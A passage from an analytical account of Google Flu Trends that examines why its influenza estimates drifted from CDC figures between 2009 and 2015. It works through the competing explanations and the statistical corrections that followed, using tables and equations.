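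Lazer and colleagues point out that the 1.13-point error was 65% of CDC's figure, and that GFT was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. GFT was therefore already overestimating in most weeks a year before the problem attracted attention.

The 2012–13 season began early and was moderately severe. Copeland and colleagues list the official and estimated percentages for the worst weeks:

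| Week beginning | CDC | GFT | Difference (points) | GFT ÷ CDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 1.83 | 1.3 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 3.97 | 1.9 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 5.78 | 2.3 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 6.04 | 2.3 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 5.19 | 2.2 |

People outside Google noticed the overestimate during the 2012-13 flu season. *More On Google Flu Trends* (WBUR, 15 January 2013) quotes Keith Winstein, a computer science graduate student at MIT, who thought the divergence could become "a cautionary tale" about relying on such models. Winstein then charted Google's estimates against CDC's data in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (2013) and marked a gap of 6.3 points for the week ending 19 January. Copeland and colleagues give a gap of 6.04 points for that week, probably because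 CDC had since revised its number upwards.

A report in *Nature* that February brought the problem to a much wider audience. Lazer and colleagues, like many others since, describe GFT's estimates as more than double CDC's. That is correct for the middle weeks of January, but GFT's peak was 74% higher than CDC's, which fell in a different week.

GFT also peaked three weeks late, in the week of 13 January, whereas CDC's percentage peaked in the week of 23 December. This error is less clear-cut than the overestimate. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, point out that people make fewer doctor visits of all kinds over Christmas, which pushes up the percentage that are for ILI. The number of ILI visits peaked in the week of 6 January, one week before GFT did. GFT's official target was the percentage, so the correct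 figure for its error is three weeks, but one week may be fairer for someone interested in when most people were ill.

Martin and colleagues also checked how often GFT came close when flu was circulating. From October 2010 to July 2013, ILI was above CDC's national baseline in 29 weeks. GFT was within 10% of the final figure in two of those weeks and never within 5%. Repeating CDC's first published figure for the previous week would have come within 10% in 12 of them. Over the whole period, the squared errors that Martin and colleagues report give an RMSE of about 1.1 points for GFT and 0.34 for the repeated figure. The winter of 2012–13 accounts for most of GFT's total squared error.

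### Ten years at three scales

The comparison by Olson and colleagues runs from June 2003 to March 2013 and covers the whole country, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City. They used CDC's ILINet data for the country and the Mid-Atlantic states, and the city health department's daily counts of emergency department visits for New York City. Some of the authors worked for that department, and their paper recommends more systems of this kind, but the national and regional results do not depend on the city's data.

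They first compared each model's fit on its training years with its fit afterwards. For the 2008 model, R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 nationally, from 0.79 to 0.27 in the Mid-Atlantic and from 0.89 to 0.03 in New York City. The 2009 model's R² fell less, from 0.94 to 0.73 nationally and from 0.77 to 0.57 in the Mid-Atlantic. In New York City it rose from 0.51 to 0.77, most likely because the training years included the huge spring wave, which the model couldn't match.

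To compare timing, Olson and colleagues dated each epidemic's onset to the first of consecutive weeks above a threshold of the baseline plus 1.96 standard deviations. The table shows how many weeks late (+) or early (−) the 2009 model was. The model's estimates before autumn 2009 are back-dated. Cells have two numbers where the official data had two peaks, and a dash where no comparison was possible.

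| Season | US onset | US peak | Mid-Atlantic onset | Mid-Atlantic peak | NYC onset | NYC peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2004–05 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1, +1 | +3 | +1 |
| 2005–06 | +2 | 0, 0 | +4 | 0, +3 | −3 | +1 |
| 2006–07 | +1 | 0, 0 | +5 | +1, +2 | +11 | 0 |
| 2007–08 | +3 | +1 | −3 | +1 | +9 | +1 |
| 2008–09 | 0 | +1 | −3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Spring 2009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
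| 2009–10 | – | 0 | – | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| 2010–11 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1, +1 | +4 | +7 |
| 2011–12 | −8 | −1 | – | – | – | +1 |
| 2012–13 | −8 | +3 | −9 | +3 | −11 | 0 |

Until 2011 the national estimates usually crossed the threshold on time or a few weeks late, which fits the earlier complaint from health departments that GFT lagged at the start of a season. In the next two seasons they crossed it eight weeks early. In 2012 they crossed it in late September, while the official data put the onset in the second half of November. In Google's own account of the system, Copeland and colleagues write that they judged accuracy mainly by the start and peak of the season and that the size of the epidemic was generally a secondary concern, but in 2012–13 GFT got the start, peak and size wrong.

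The next table gives the size of the three main epidemics, using the model in operation at the time.

| Epidemic | Place | Official peak (%) | GFT (%) | Excess ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | United States | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| | Mid-Atlantic | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| | New York City | 14.3 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| Autumn 2009 | United States | 7.7 | 7.1 | 0.74 |
| | Mid-Atlantic | 8.3 | 7.0 | 0.77 |
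| | New York City | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.92 |
| 2012–13 | United States | 6.1 | 10.6 | 2.68 |
| | Mid-Atlantic | 5.7 | 13.0 | 2.08 |
| | New York City | 5.9 | 12.7 | 2.96 |

A single measure is not enough to judge GFT's accuracy. In New York City's autumn wave, GFT's peak height and total excess were both close to the official figures, but it peaked three weeks early, and R² was only 0.51. Shifting the series by three weeks raised R² to 0.89.

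In 2012–13, by contrast, GFT's estimates correlated well with official ILI but were far too high. R² was 0.90 nationally and 0.94 in New York City, among the better results of the decade. The error appears in the slope of the regression line, which R² does not measure. Each additional point of official ILI went with 1.91 additional points in GFT nationally and 2.63 in New York City. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend judging such systems on onset, peak and cumulative size as well as on correlation.

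### Errors by season

The last table summarises the national record. Its final column gives a measure of typical error across the country and its ten federal health regions, calculated as the square root of the mean squared errors in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019). Kandula and Shaman consider GFT's errors less substantial than earlier studies had reported. For 2010–11, the direction of error is based on the Mid-Atlantic states only.

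| Season | Model | Direction | Size of error, national | RMSE, nation and regions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2008 | Far too low | Registered 3% of the excess | – |
| 2009–10 | 2009 | Too low | Autumn peak 0.6 points low; excess 26% low | 0.52 |
| 2010–11 | 2009 | Slightly low | Peak two weeks late | 0.74 |
| 2011–12 | 2009 | Too high | Up to 1.13 points (65%); onset eight weeks early | 0.59 |
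| 2012–13 | 2009 | Far too high | Up to 6.04 points (134%); peak three weeks late | 2.42 |

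## Why the estimates drifted: the explanations tested

GFT's estimates were far too low in spring 2009, then too high almost every week from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. The overestimate grew from about 65% in the first week of January 2012 to 133% a year later. Researchers have blamed queries that matched flu only by chance or because both are seasonal, news coverage, changes to Google's search page, Google's failure to adjust the model, and flaws in the CDC data. Each explanation accounts for some of the errors but not others.

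### How extra searches inflate an estimate

GFT's equation had a single input, the query fraction, so anything that raised flu searches raised the estimate. Suppose people in a region make a million searches a week. Of these people, 800 have a flu-like illness and make an average of 1.5 flu searches each, and the healthy people make another 800 in total. That gives 2,000 flu searches, a query fraction of 0.2%. With the invented coefficients from the earlier example (β₀ = 2, β₁ = 0.9), the estimate is 2.7%. Assume the true ILI percentage is also 2.7% in every row below.

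| Situation | Searches by ill people | Searches by healthy people | Query fraction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour | 800 × 1.5 = 1,200 | 800 | 0.20% | 2.7% |
| Search page suggests more flu searches | 800 × 2.5 = 2,000 | 800 | 0.28% | 3.6% |
| News makes healthy people search | 800 × 1.5 = 1,200 | 3,000 | 0.42% | 5.1% |
| Both | 800 × 2.5 = 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.50% | 5.9% |

In the news row, the logit of 0.0042 is −5.47, so logit(P) = 2 + 0.9 × (−5.47) = −2.92, and P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.92) = 5.1%. The estimate has almost doubled although nobody else has fallen ill. Suggestions alone could have produced the same estimate if they had led each ill person to make 4.25 searches, because the total would again be 4,200. The equation uses only the total, so the estimate can't show whether news or suggestions raised it.

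The calculation also works backwards, from the flu estimates to the query fraction. For the week of 13 January 2013, GFT estimated 10.56% and CDC reported 4.52%. Google never published the model's coefficient, but if it was between 0.9 and 1, the query fraction that week was 2.5 to 2.8 times the value that would have matched CDC's figure.

Healthy people could have made many of those searches, because they greatly outnumber people with flu and search for it more than one might expect. In *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021) asked 654 members of a US panel, whose browsing they could track, about illness during the 2014–15 season. Trained coders then picked out the searches that someone with flu symptoms might make. People in households that reported fever and cough made such searches at only 1.57 times the rate of people in other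 households (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.34).

About a third of the respondents reported flu-like illness in the household. If that were true of the whole population, a ratio of 1.57 would mean that more than half of flu searches came from households that had no such illness all season. This calculation is rough because the sample deliberately included many people who had searched for flu, and the survey compared whole seasons, not weeks. The ratio also varied widely between groups. Fathers made over eight times as many flu searches when their children were ill, though this estimate is very imprecise. Mothers searched often whether their children were ill or not.

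### Queries that tracked the winter

The best-known analysis of GFT's errors is *The Parable of Google Flu*, which David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani published in *Science* in March 2014. They use the term "big data hubris" for the often unstated assumption that big data can replace traditional data collection and analysis rather than supplement them. As an example, they argue that Google had so many candidate queries and so few data points that it was very likely to find queries that had matched past flu seasons but had no connection to flu. They call the first model "part flu detector, part winter detector" and say it missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic because that wave came out of season.

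The evidence supports a milder version of this explanation. The first model's queries were all about illness, but many were about bronchitis, pneumonia and other complications, and these tracked flu much less closely in spring 2009 than in an ordinary winter.

Lampos and colleagues, who had access to Google's query logs, found a similar weakness in a later season. They rebuilt a model of GFT's type, using only data from before each test season to choose its queries and fit it. The rebuilt model's estimates were much too high over 21 weeks from December 2011 to April 2012. In those weeks, the query "rsv" (respiratory syncytial virus, a different winter infection) supplied on average 24.5% of the signal, compared with 17.5% for "flu symptoms" and 6.2% for the cough medicine benzonatate.

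This result shows how much an estimate could depend on one query once Google had added all the queries together. It doesn't prove that "rsv" misled the public GFT in the same winter, because the rebuilt model had only 66 queries, and queries about related diseases had made up very little of the public model's search volume when Google built it.

Better statistical methods reduced this problem but did not remove it. In 2012–13, a model that gave each query its own coefficient still used "muscle building supplements", "cold feet" and "chemical formula for sugar". Each made a small contribution, between 0.9% and 1.7%.

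Seasonal queries can't explain all of GFT's errors. A model that partly measures winter will produce a similar curve each year, so it should be too high in mild seasons and too low in severe ones. GFT was too high in the mild 2011–12 season, but its overestimate was larger in 2012–13, when flu came early and was moderately severe. Google had also replaced most of the queries about flu complications by then.

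### News coverage

Google's own explanation for the 2012–13 error was that heavy news coverage had probably led worried people to search for flu. Copeland and colleagues, who gave this explanation in 2013, concluded that the model was susceptible to such coverage.

Google had known of the problem since the launch. In November 2008 the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries as an example, and searches for it rose immediately. Google therefore used "spike detectors", which compared each query's latest count with the range expected from its past and removed sharp rises. Its engineers had found that most news-driven spikes lasted 3 to 7 days, so they designed the detectors for those and did not allow for searches that stayed unusually high for a whole season. Google's Christian Stefansen wrote in a blog post, quoted in eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season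 Approaches*, that early 2013 had brought more flu-related searches in the United States "than ever before".

Twitter data provide independent evidence for a news effect in the same season. *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) counted tweets in two ways. The keyword count included every tweet with a flu keyword. The infection count used a statistical classifier, trained on tweets that people had labelled, to keep only those that reported an actual infection. "I hope I don't get the flu" would enter the keyword count but not the infection count.

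| 2012–13 season, United States | Keyword tweets | Infection tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with CDC's ILI figures | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Direction of large weekly changes correct | 46% | 85% |

The keyword count jumped after a CDC press release on 3 December, again around 1 January, when many outlets ran stories about the epidemic, and again in early April, after a CDC press conference on bird flu in China. The infection count rose slightly or not at all. So news made people write about flu when they didn't have it. It is less certain that news affected their searches in the same way, and the December and April jumps came well away from mid-January, when GFT's error was largest. After Broniatowski and colleagues removed the seasonal trend from the data, the two counts also correlated almost equally well with CDC's figures, at 0.78 and 0.82.

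The effect has since appeared in searches too. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* reports that US searches for flu peaked at about the same time as searches for COVID-19, and that nothing in CDC's flu data matched this peak.

Lazer and colleagues, in their follow-up to the *Science* paper, called the evidence for Google's explanation that news coverage caused the errors "tenuous". Google had published a chart of news volume beside GFT's errors. The chart was labelled as covering 2004 to 2013, but the news line appears to begin only in 2010, so it leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when coverage was at least as heavy and the 2009 model's estimates were fairly accurate. Google did not disclose the source of its news data.

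The 2009 model's training data covered the bird flu scare, the first wave of the pandemic and the start of the second, which weakens the point about earlier scares. The model's good results in the rest of the second wave are better evidence because it was not trained on that period.

The more serious objection is that GFT was persistently too high from August 2011, more than a year before the heavy coverage of 2012–13. The problem looked new because Google measured its errors in percentage points, and ILI was so low in the winter of 2011–12 that even a large proportional error came to little more than one point.

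While the season was under way, *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2013) compared GFT with CDC's figures region by region to see whether GFT had drifted upwards since coverage intensified in early December. In most regions GFT was a little high, but the change within the season was much smaller than an earlier, mistaken version of the analysis had suggested. The check came too early to include the largest errors.

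### Google's repair

Google made two changes for the 2013–14 season and applied them to its US estimates from 1 August 2013. One reduced the influence of certain queries when news coverage of flu was heavy, using a separate measure of that coverage. Google did not publish the formula.

The other replaced the single sum of queries with a method called Elastic Net, which gives each query its own coefficient. With hundreds of weeks of data and a far larger number of queries, ordinary regression has no unique solution. Elastic Net gets round this by penalising large coefficients. With everything on the logit scale, it chooses the intercept β and the coefficients w to minimise

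Σₜ (yₜ − β − Σ_q w_q x_q,ₜ)² + λ₁ Σ_q |w_q| + λ₂ Σ_q w_q²

where yₜ is ILI in week t and x_q,ₜ is the query fraction of query q. The λ₁ penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those queries from the model. The λ₂ penalty spreads the weight over queries that rise and fall together, so that the estimate depends less on any one of them.

### Changes to the search page

Lazer and his co-authors thought that Google itself was more likely than the news to have caused the drift. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, they use "algorithm dynamics" to mean the changes that engineers make to a service and the changes in how people use it. GFT's design assumed a stable relation between illness and searching, but other teams at Google were working to change how people searched.

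They point to two changes in particular. In June 2011 Google reported that its results pages suggested related searches, so someone who searched for flu might see a link to a search for flu treatments, and clicking it would count as another search. In February 2012 Google reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" returned possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to search for the difference between a cold and flu. Advertising gave Google a commercial reason to encourage further searches, though Google was also trying to make the results more useful.

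The researchers looked for traces of these changes using Google Correlate, a public tool that found the queries most similar to a given time series. They compared the queries that matched GFT's estimates with those that matched the CDC's figures. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu closely tracked GFT's errors, as one would expect if the new features had increased those searches.

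The dates of the changes also fit the pattern of errors. GFT's long run of overestimates began two months after the June 2011 change, and the February 2012 change came before the winter with the largest errors. News coverage doesn't explain when the run began or how long it lasted.

But this evidence is circumstantial. Google reported 86 changes to its search algorithm in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any error would have come shortly after some change. Google Correlate picks its matches from a huge number of queries over a short period, which Lazer and his co-authors criticise GFT for doing. People worried by the news would also search for treatments and for ways to tell a cold from flu.

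A permanent change to the search page should also inflate estimates by a similar proportion every week. But GFT's overestimate rose from 30% in the week of 23 December 2012 to 133% two weeks later. Part of that jump reflects the usual Christmas dip in doctor visits. If the rest was real, it fits a burst of flu news better than a feature that had been in place for most of the year.

Users could in principle manipulate such a system, as companies and political campaigns have done to get their topics trending on Twitter. Lazer and his co-authors found no sign that anyone had done this to GFT.

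### A model that nobody adjusted

Whatever raised the searches, anyone could see the error within about two weeks by comparing GFT with the CDC's figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* shows that the errors were predictable. If GFT was too high one week, it was usually too high the next, and the size and direction of the error varied with the time of year. A better model would use these patterns to correct its estimates.

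Doornik's simple correction amounts to subtracting GFT's error from two weeks earlier. It would have lowered the estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 from 10.56% to 6.59% and removed about two-thirds of the error. It would have helped less a week earlier, because the error was growing quickly.

Lazer and his co-authors compared GFT with two regression models. One used only CDC's past figures and the time of year. In the version that they set out in their follow-up paper, it is

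ILIₜ = α + β₁ILIₜ₋₂ + β₂ILIₜ₋₃ + β₃ILIₜ₋₄ + γ(week of year) + error

The combined model added GFT's current estimate and its recent errors:

ILIₜ = α + β₁GFTₜ + β₂ILIₜ₋₂ + β₃(GFTₜ₋₂ − ILIₜ₋₂) + β₄(GFTₜ₋₃ − ILIₜ₋₃) + γ(week of year) + error

The *Science* paper gives these mean absolute errors for weeks not used in fitting:

| Model | MAE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GFT alone | 0.486 |
| Past CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 |
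| GFT, past CDC figures, GFT's past errors and time of year | 0.232 |

All the differences are statistically significant. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current ILI than GFT did. But the combined model's error was a quarter lower than that of the model without searches, so the searches still contained useful information. Lazer and his co-authors concluded that GFT "could have largely healed itself" if Google had used CDC's figures in this way.

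As in Doornik's comparison, the CDC-based models benefited from revised figures that nobody had at the time. Kandula and Shaman raise this objection, as does *Twitter improves influenza forecasting* (Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski, 2014).

Google could also have refitted the model, with or without recent CDC figures in the equation. Copeland and colleagues explain that Google evaluated GFT after every season but had not updated it since 2009 because it had performed well. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) attributes the drift partly to this lack of updates, and *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) concludes that Google should have refitted the model before 2011.

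Google's own trials partly show how much refitting would have helped. The table covers the five weeks from 23 December 2012, when CDC's figure was between 4.22% and 6.07%. The average errors are calculated from the weekly estimates that Copeland and colleagues list.

| Model | Estimate, week of 13 January (CDC: 4.52%) | Average error over five weeks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GFT as published | 10.56% | 4.6 |
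| Same model, retrained on 2003–2012 data | 8.21% | 2.4 |
| Lasso (a method like Elastic Net, without the λ₂ penalty) | 6.88% | 1.9 |
| Bayesian structural time series | 6.27% | 1.7 |
| Elastic Net | 5.82% | 1.1 |

Retraining alone removed nearly half of the error, and Elastic Net removed about three-quarters. Copeland and colleagues describe the news adjustment as a separate improvement, so these gains apparently don't depend on it. But the table covers only the five weeks that prompted the work, so it probably makes the method Google chose look better than it is.

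These results suggest that news coverage may explain some of the error, since even the best model still overestimated flu in January. They also suggest that the effect depended heavily on which queries a model used and how it weighted them. The rebuilt model of Lampos and colleagues supports this. It was trained only on earlier seasons, and its average error in the ten peak weeks of 2012–13 was 16%, far below that of GFT as published. If news had raised all flu searches equally, choosing new queries would not have helped so much.

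But refitting the model every year did not reliably prevent large errors. In 2011–12, the rebuilt model, which had also been trained on all the earlier seasons, was off by an average of 55% in the eight peak weeks. That winter, "rsv" supplied a quarter of the model's signal.

### Flaws in the CDC data

GFT's errors are the differences between its estimates and CDC's figures, so inaccuracies in CDC's figures could account for some of them. Copeland and colleagues asked whether GFT had detected illness that CDC's figures missed, but they did not pursue the question.

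CDC's network gives an incomplete picture of illness because it records only people who go to a doctor. Lampos and colleagues note that children and the elderly account for most visits. In the survey by Wojcik and colleagues, 33% of respondents had looked up their symptoms online without consulting a health provider, 26% had done both, and 6% had only consulted a provider. If ill people became less likely to see a doctor but kept searching, GFT would appear to drift upwards even if it tracked illness perfectly.

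The error in 2012–13 was too large to have been caused mainly by ill people staying away from doctors. More than half of those who would normally have gone would have had to stay away to produce the gap in mid-January. New York City's emergency departments, which report separately from CDC's network, also recorded a peak less than half as high as GFT's. The infection tweets rose and fell with CDC's figures too, although they are evidence only for the shape of the curve, not its height.

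Revisions to CDC's data are also too small to explain much of the drift. Kandula and Shaman compared the first published figures with the final ones over six seasons. The typical national revision, calculated from their mean squared errors, was about 0.2 points, while GFT's error in January 2013 reached 6 points. Revisions were much larger in some regions, and in the federal region that includes California, CDC's first figures were about as far from the final ones as GFT's estimates were.

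### Replies to the critics

In July 2014, the group that had built the Twitter system replied to the *Science* paper. Their reply, *Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2014), argued for Twitter as a source of health data. Lazer and his co-authors answered in the same issue, agreeing that Twitter had considerable scientific potential and the advantage of public data, and that not every big data project shared GFT's problems.

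But they held that the risks were not unique to GFT. Twitter's user base and habits had changed greatly within a few years, its operators constantly adjusted how it chose trending topics, and people could pay for posts from automated accounts. They also cited a study in which tweets about zombies were moderately good indicators of flu. The exchange did not produce new evidence about GFT's errors. Broniatowski and colleagues had by then shown that a system could filter out much of the chatter if its builders could read the messages. Searches are harder to filter because sick and healthy people can both type "flu symptoms".

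Kandula and Shaman made a more direct challenge in 2019, arguing that GFT's bad reputation is "probably misplaced" because people judged it against goals it was not designed to meet. Google had offered it as a supplement to official surveillance, but critics mostly tested how well it could replace the CDC's figures.

For a fairer comparison, they used an archive of CDC's figures as first published. To see what GFT could have contributed, they also corrected its estimates with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest's inputs were GFT's current estimate and both GFT's and CDC's figures for the previous three weeks. The table gives the RMSE, in percentage points, for the country and its ten health regions.

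| Season | GFT | CDC's first figure | One-week-ahead forecast from CDC data | Corrected GFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.52 | 0.44 | – | – |
| 2010–11 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 2011–12 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 2012–13 | 2.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 2013–14 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 2014–15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The winter of 2012–13 accounts for about three-quarters of GFT's squared error over the six seasons. The correction reduced GFT's mean squared error by 89% that winter and by 44% over the other five seasons. Adding the corrected estimates to a standard forecasting model lowered the mean squared error of its forecasts for the next one to four weeks from 0.761 to 0.605.

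Corrected GFT was more accurate than one-week-ahead estimates in four of the five seasons, but less accurate than CDC's first figures in four of the five. Kandula and Shaman conclude that corrected GFT was more accurate than CDC's first figure, but their results don't quite support that. They compared corrected GFT with the one-week-ahead estimates, whose errors are much larger than those they report elsewhere for CDC's first figures. Since CDC's first figure came out about a week after GFT's estimate, the comparison with one-week-ahead estimates is the relevant one for someone who needed a number at once.

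Their reappraisal makes a persuasive case for the value of search data, but a weaker one for GFT as Google ran it. Even without 2012–13, GFT's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of CDC's first figures. The correction that rescued GFT was to add recent CDC data, as Lazer and his co-authors had recommended five years earlier.

### Why the causes can't be separated

Researchers would need daily or weekly counts for each query in the model to separate the effect of news from the effect of changes to the search page. A big news story should raise searches within a day or so, and the rise should fade with the coverage. A new search feature should cause a lasting increase starting on its launch date, mainly in the queries it suggests. Researchers might also be able to tell from Google's logs whether people typed a query or clicked on a suggestion.

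Google never released the query list or the search logs. Lazer and his co-authors tried to reconstruct the model with Google Correlate, but the tool offered only national data, while Google had built GFT from regional data. The tool also returned none of the example queries in Google's papers, and Lazer and his co-authors suspected that Google had chosen those examples to disguise the real queries. Lampos and colleagues did have the logs, but the query influences they published come from their own rebuilt model. Nobody outside Google can check how many of the roughly 160 queries in the public model followed the winter, the news or Google's own search suggestions.

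The causes may also have reinforced each other. A news story could bring a healthy person to Google, and the suggestions on the results page could turn one search into three. In the invented example, news adds 2,200 searches and suggestions add 800, but if healthy people also follow the suggestions, the two together add more than 3,000. Even someone with the full logs might not be able to assign each cause a definite share of the error.

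## Repairs and closure, 2013 to 2015, and the models that recalibrate

Google's 2013 revision reduced the effect of news-driven searches and gave each query its own coefficient, but it still did not use recent CDC figures. Google added those figures in October 2014 and stopped publishing estimates less than ten months later. Meanwhile, researchers outside the company were building models that adjusted to new CDC data every week.

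### The 2013–14 season

Lazer and colleagues evaluated the revised model after about thirty weeks. In the six weeks for which they had estimates from both versions, the revised model's estimates were 12.4% lower on average. GFT's estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks after the revision, compared with 100 of 108 before it.

GFT's mean absolute error was 0.211 percentage points, slightly below the 0.233 of a model that used only past CDC figures and the time of year. The combined model, which also corrected for GFT's recent errors, had an error of 0.085. None of these national differences is statistically significant because the comparison covers so few weeks, but the combined model's advantage across the ten health regions is significant (p < 0.001). GFT's errors still persisted from one week to the next, nationally and in nine of the ten regions.

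Lazer and colleagues estimated that GFT overshot the peak by about 30%, while Martin and colleagues found GFT's peak only 9% higher than CDC's and one week later. CDC's percentage peaked in Christmas week, so the 30% figure may come from comparing GFT's peak with CDC's lower figure for the following week.

Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether Google had improved the link between searches and illness or had merely lowered all the estimates. They warned that a model that discounts searches during heavy news coverage might underestimate a season with both heavy coverage and a lot of flu. They also found two different estimates for 6 October 2013 in Google's files, 1.405% on the main download page and 0.328% in a file of back-dated estimates, although Google attributed both to the 2013 model. CDC's figure was 1.27%. Lazer and colleagues tried to ask Google about the discrepancy but got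 no answer.

### CDC data enter the model

Google announced the next version of GFT on 31 October 2014. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, wrote that the new US model would use CDC's figures as the season progressed, "like many of the best performing methods" in the literature. *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (New York Times, 2014) linked the change to criticism that GFT had consistently overestimated flu.

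Stefansen's account of the earlier models does not quite match the one Copeland and other Google engineers had given a year before. He wrote that Google had retrained the original model once a year, but they had said it had not been updated since 2009. He also described the 2013–14 model as "still using the original method", but they had announced a switch to Elastic Net.

The new model ran for only one full season, 2014–15. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* gives national figures that allow a comparison between GFT and the persistence baseline, which repeats CDC's figure for the previous week. In 2013–14, GFT's RMSE was 0.345 points, about the same as the baseline's 0.350. In 2014–15, GFT's RMSE was 0.33 points, about 30% lower than the baseline's 0.47. One season is little evidence, but the improvement is what one would expect from adding CDC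 data.

### The end of public estimates

On 20 August 2015 Google announced that it would stop maintaining its own Flu Trends website. The last weekly estimate was for the week ending 15 August. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) presented the decision as a change of role. Google would "empower institutions who specialize in infectious disease research" to build their own models, and would supply search data on flu and dengue directly to partners. The post named Columbia University's school of public health, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, and CDC's influenza division. The historical estimates would stay available to everyone.

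Google did not mention GFT's errors in the announcement, but others have inferred from the public record that they led to the closure. The essay *Bring back Google Flu Trends* places the closure after the missed pandemic wave and the overestimate of 2012–13, and Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* says the service "died of embarrassment". The errors may well have made the service less attractive to maintain, but Google kept it running after its worst season and closed it after one in which it had performed better than the persistence baseline.

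### Correcting GFT's output

Outsiders could not change GFT's queries, but they could adjust its published estimates. Martin and colleagues noticed that GFT's percentage changes from week to week were more reliable than its levels. They therefore started from CDC's first published figure for the previous week and applied a share, c, of the percentage change in GFT:

estimateₜ = CDCₜ₋₁ × [1 + c × (GFTₜ − GFTₜ₋₁) ÷ GFTₜ₋₁]

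A regression on the data for 2010–13 gave c = 0.65. A value below 1 means that GFT's swings were proportionally larger than CDC's.

In the week of 13 January 2013, when GFT peaked, its estimate rose from 10.11% to 10.56%, an increase of 4.5%. Multiplying that increase by 0.65 gives 2.9%. CDC's figure for the previous week was 4.33%, so the corrected estimate is 4.33 × 1.029 = 4.46%. CDC later reported 4.52%. This example uses CDC's revised figure for the previous week, whereas a real-time estimate would have used the first published one. The method did worst at the turn of the year, when CDC's percentage fell sharply after Christmas and the corrected estimate was 1.3 percentage points too high.

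The table shows the sum of squared errors in each period.

| Estimate | October 2010 – July 2013 | July 2013 – March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| GFT as published | 177.4 | 3.8 |
| CDC's first figure for the previous week | 17.0 | 5.7 |
| GFT corrected with c = 0.65 | 12.1 | 2.1 |

In the first period, nearly all the improvement came from starting with CDC's figure. Repeating that figure removed 90% of GFT's squared error, and adding GFT's weekly changes then removed 29% of the remaining error.

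Using data from before the 2012–13 season, Martin and colleagues got almost the same value of c, 0.66, so someone could have made the correction in time. They describe c as stable, but the best value for 2013–14, after Google's revision, was 1.1, and the regional values ranged from 0.35 to 1.0. A fixed c can also become outdated, although its errors don't build up, because every estimate starts from a new CDC figure.

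Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, refitted the correction every week. Their baseline model estimated ILI from past ILI values and the model's own past errors. A second model added GFT's current estimate. With both models fitted only to the previous 16 weeks, adding GFT lowered the mean absolute error by 21.3% between January 2010 and September 2013. The reduction was 16.0% with 32 weeks and 52.7% with four weeks. The four-week figure overstates GFT's contribution, because the baseline model was much less accurate when fitted to only four weeks.

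### Reweighting the queries

This kind of correction treats GFT as a single number, so it can't discount one misleading query and keep the rest. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google*, worked with individual queries instead. They took the 100 queries that Google Correlate matched most closely to ILI up to March 2009, without removing any by hand. The list included "harlem globetrotters" and "spring break dates". Each week they refitted a Lasso regression, with a separate coefficient for every query, to CDC figures that ended two weeks earlier.

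| Period | RMSE, GFT (points) | RMSE, weekly refitted model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First pandemic wave, 2009 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second pandemic wave, 2009 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| December 2009 – September 2012 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2012–13 season | 2.2 | 0.9 |

For 2009, the GFT column gives the original model's estimates. In 2012–13 the refitted model still overestimated the peak, at 7.7% against CDC's 6.1%. Two weeks later, once the error had appeared in the CDC data, the model's coefficients changed. "Flu incubation" began to lower the estimate, and "flu symptoms" gained weight. The model's correlation with ILI that season was slightly lower than GFT's (0.919 against 0.927), but its typical error was less than half as large.

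Lampos and colleagues had Google's own query data and allowed for curved relationships between searches and illness. Their method, a Gaussian process, estimates ILI for the current week from past weeks with similar search patterns. They first selected queries with Elastic Net, then sorted them into ten clusters whose volumes rose and fell together. The similarity between two weeks is

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ σᵢ² exp(−‖cᵢ − cᵢ′‖² ÷ 2ℓᵢ²) + noise

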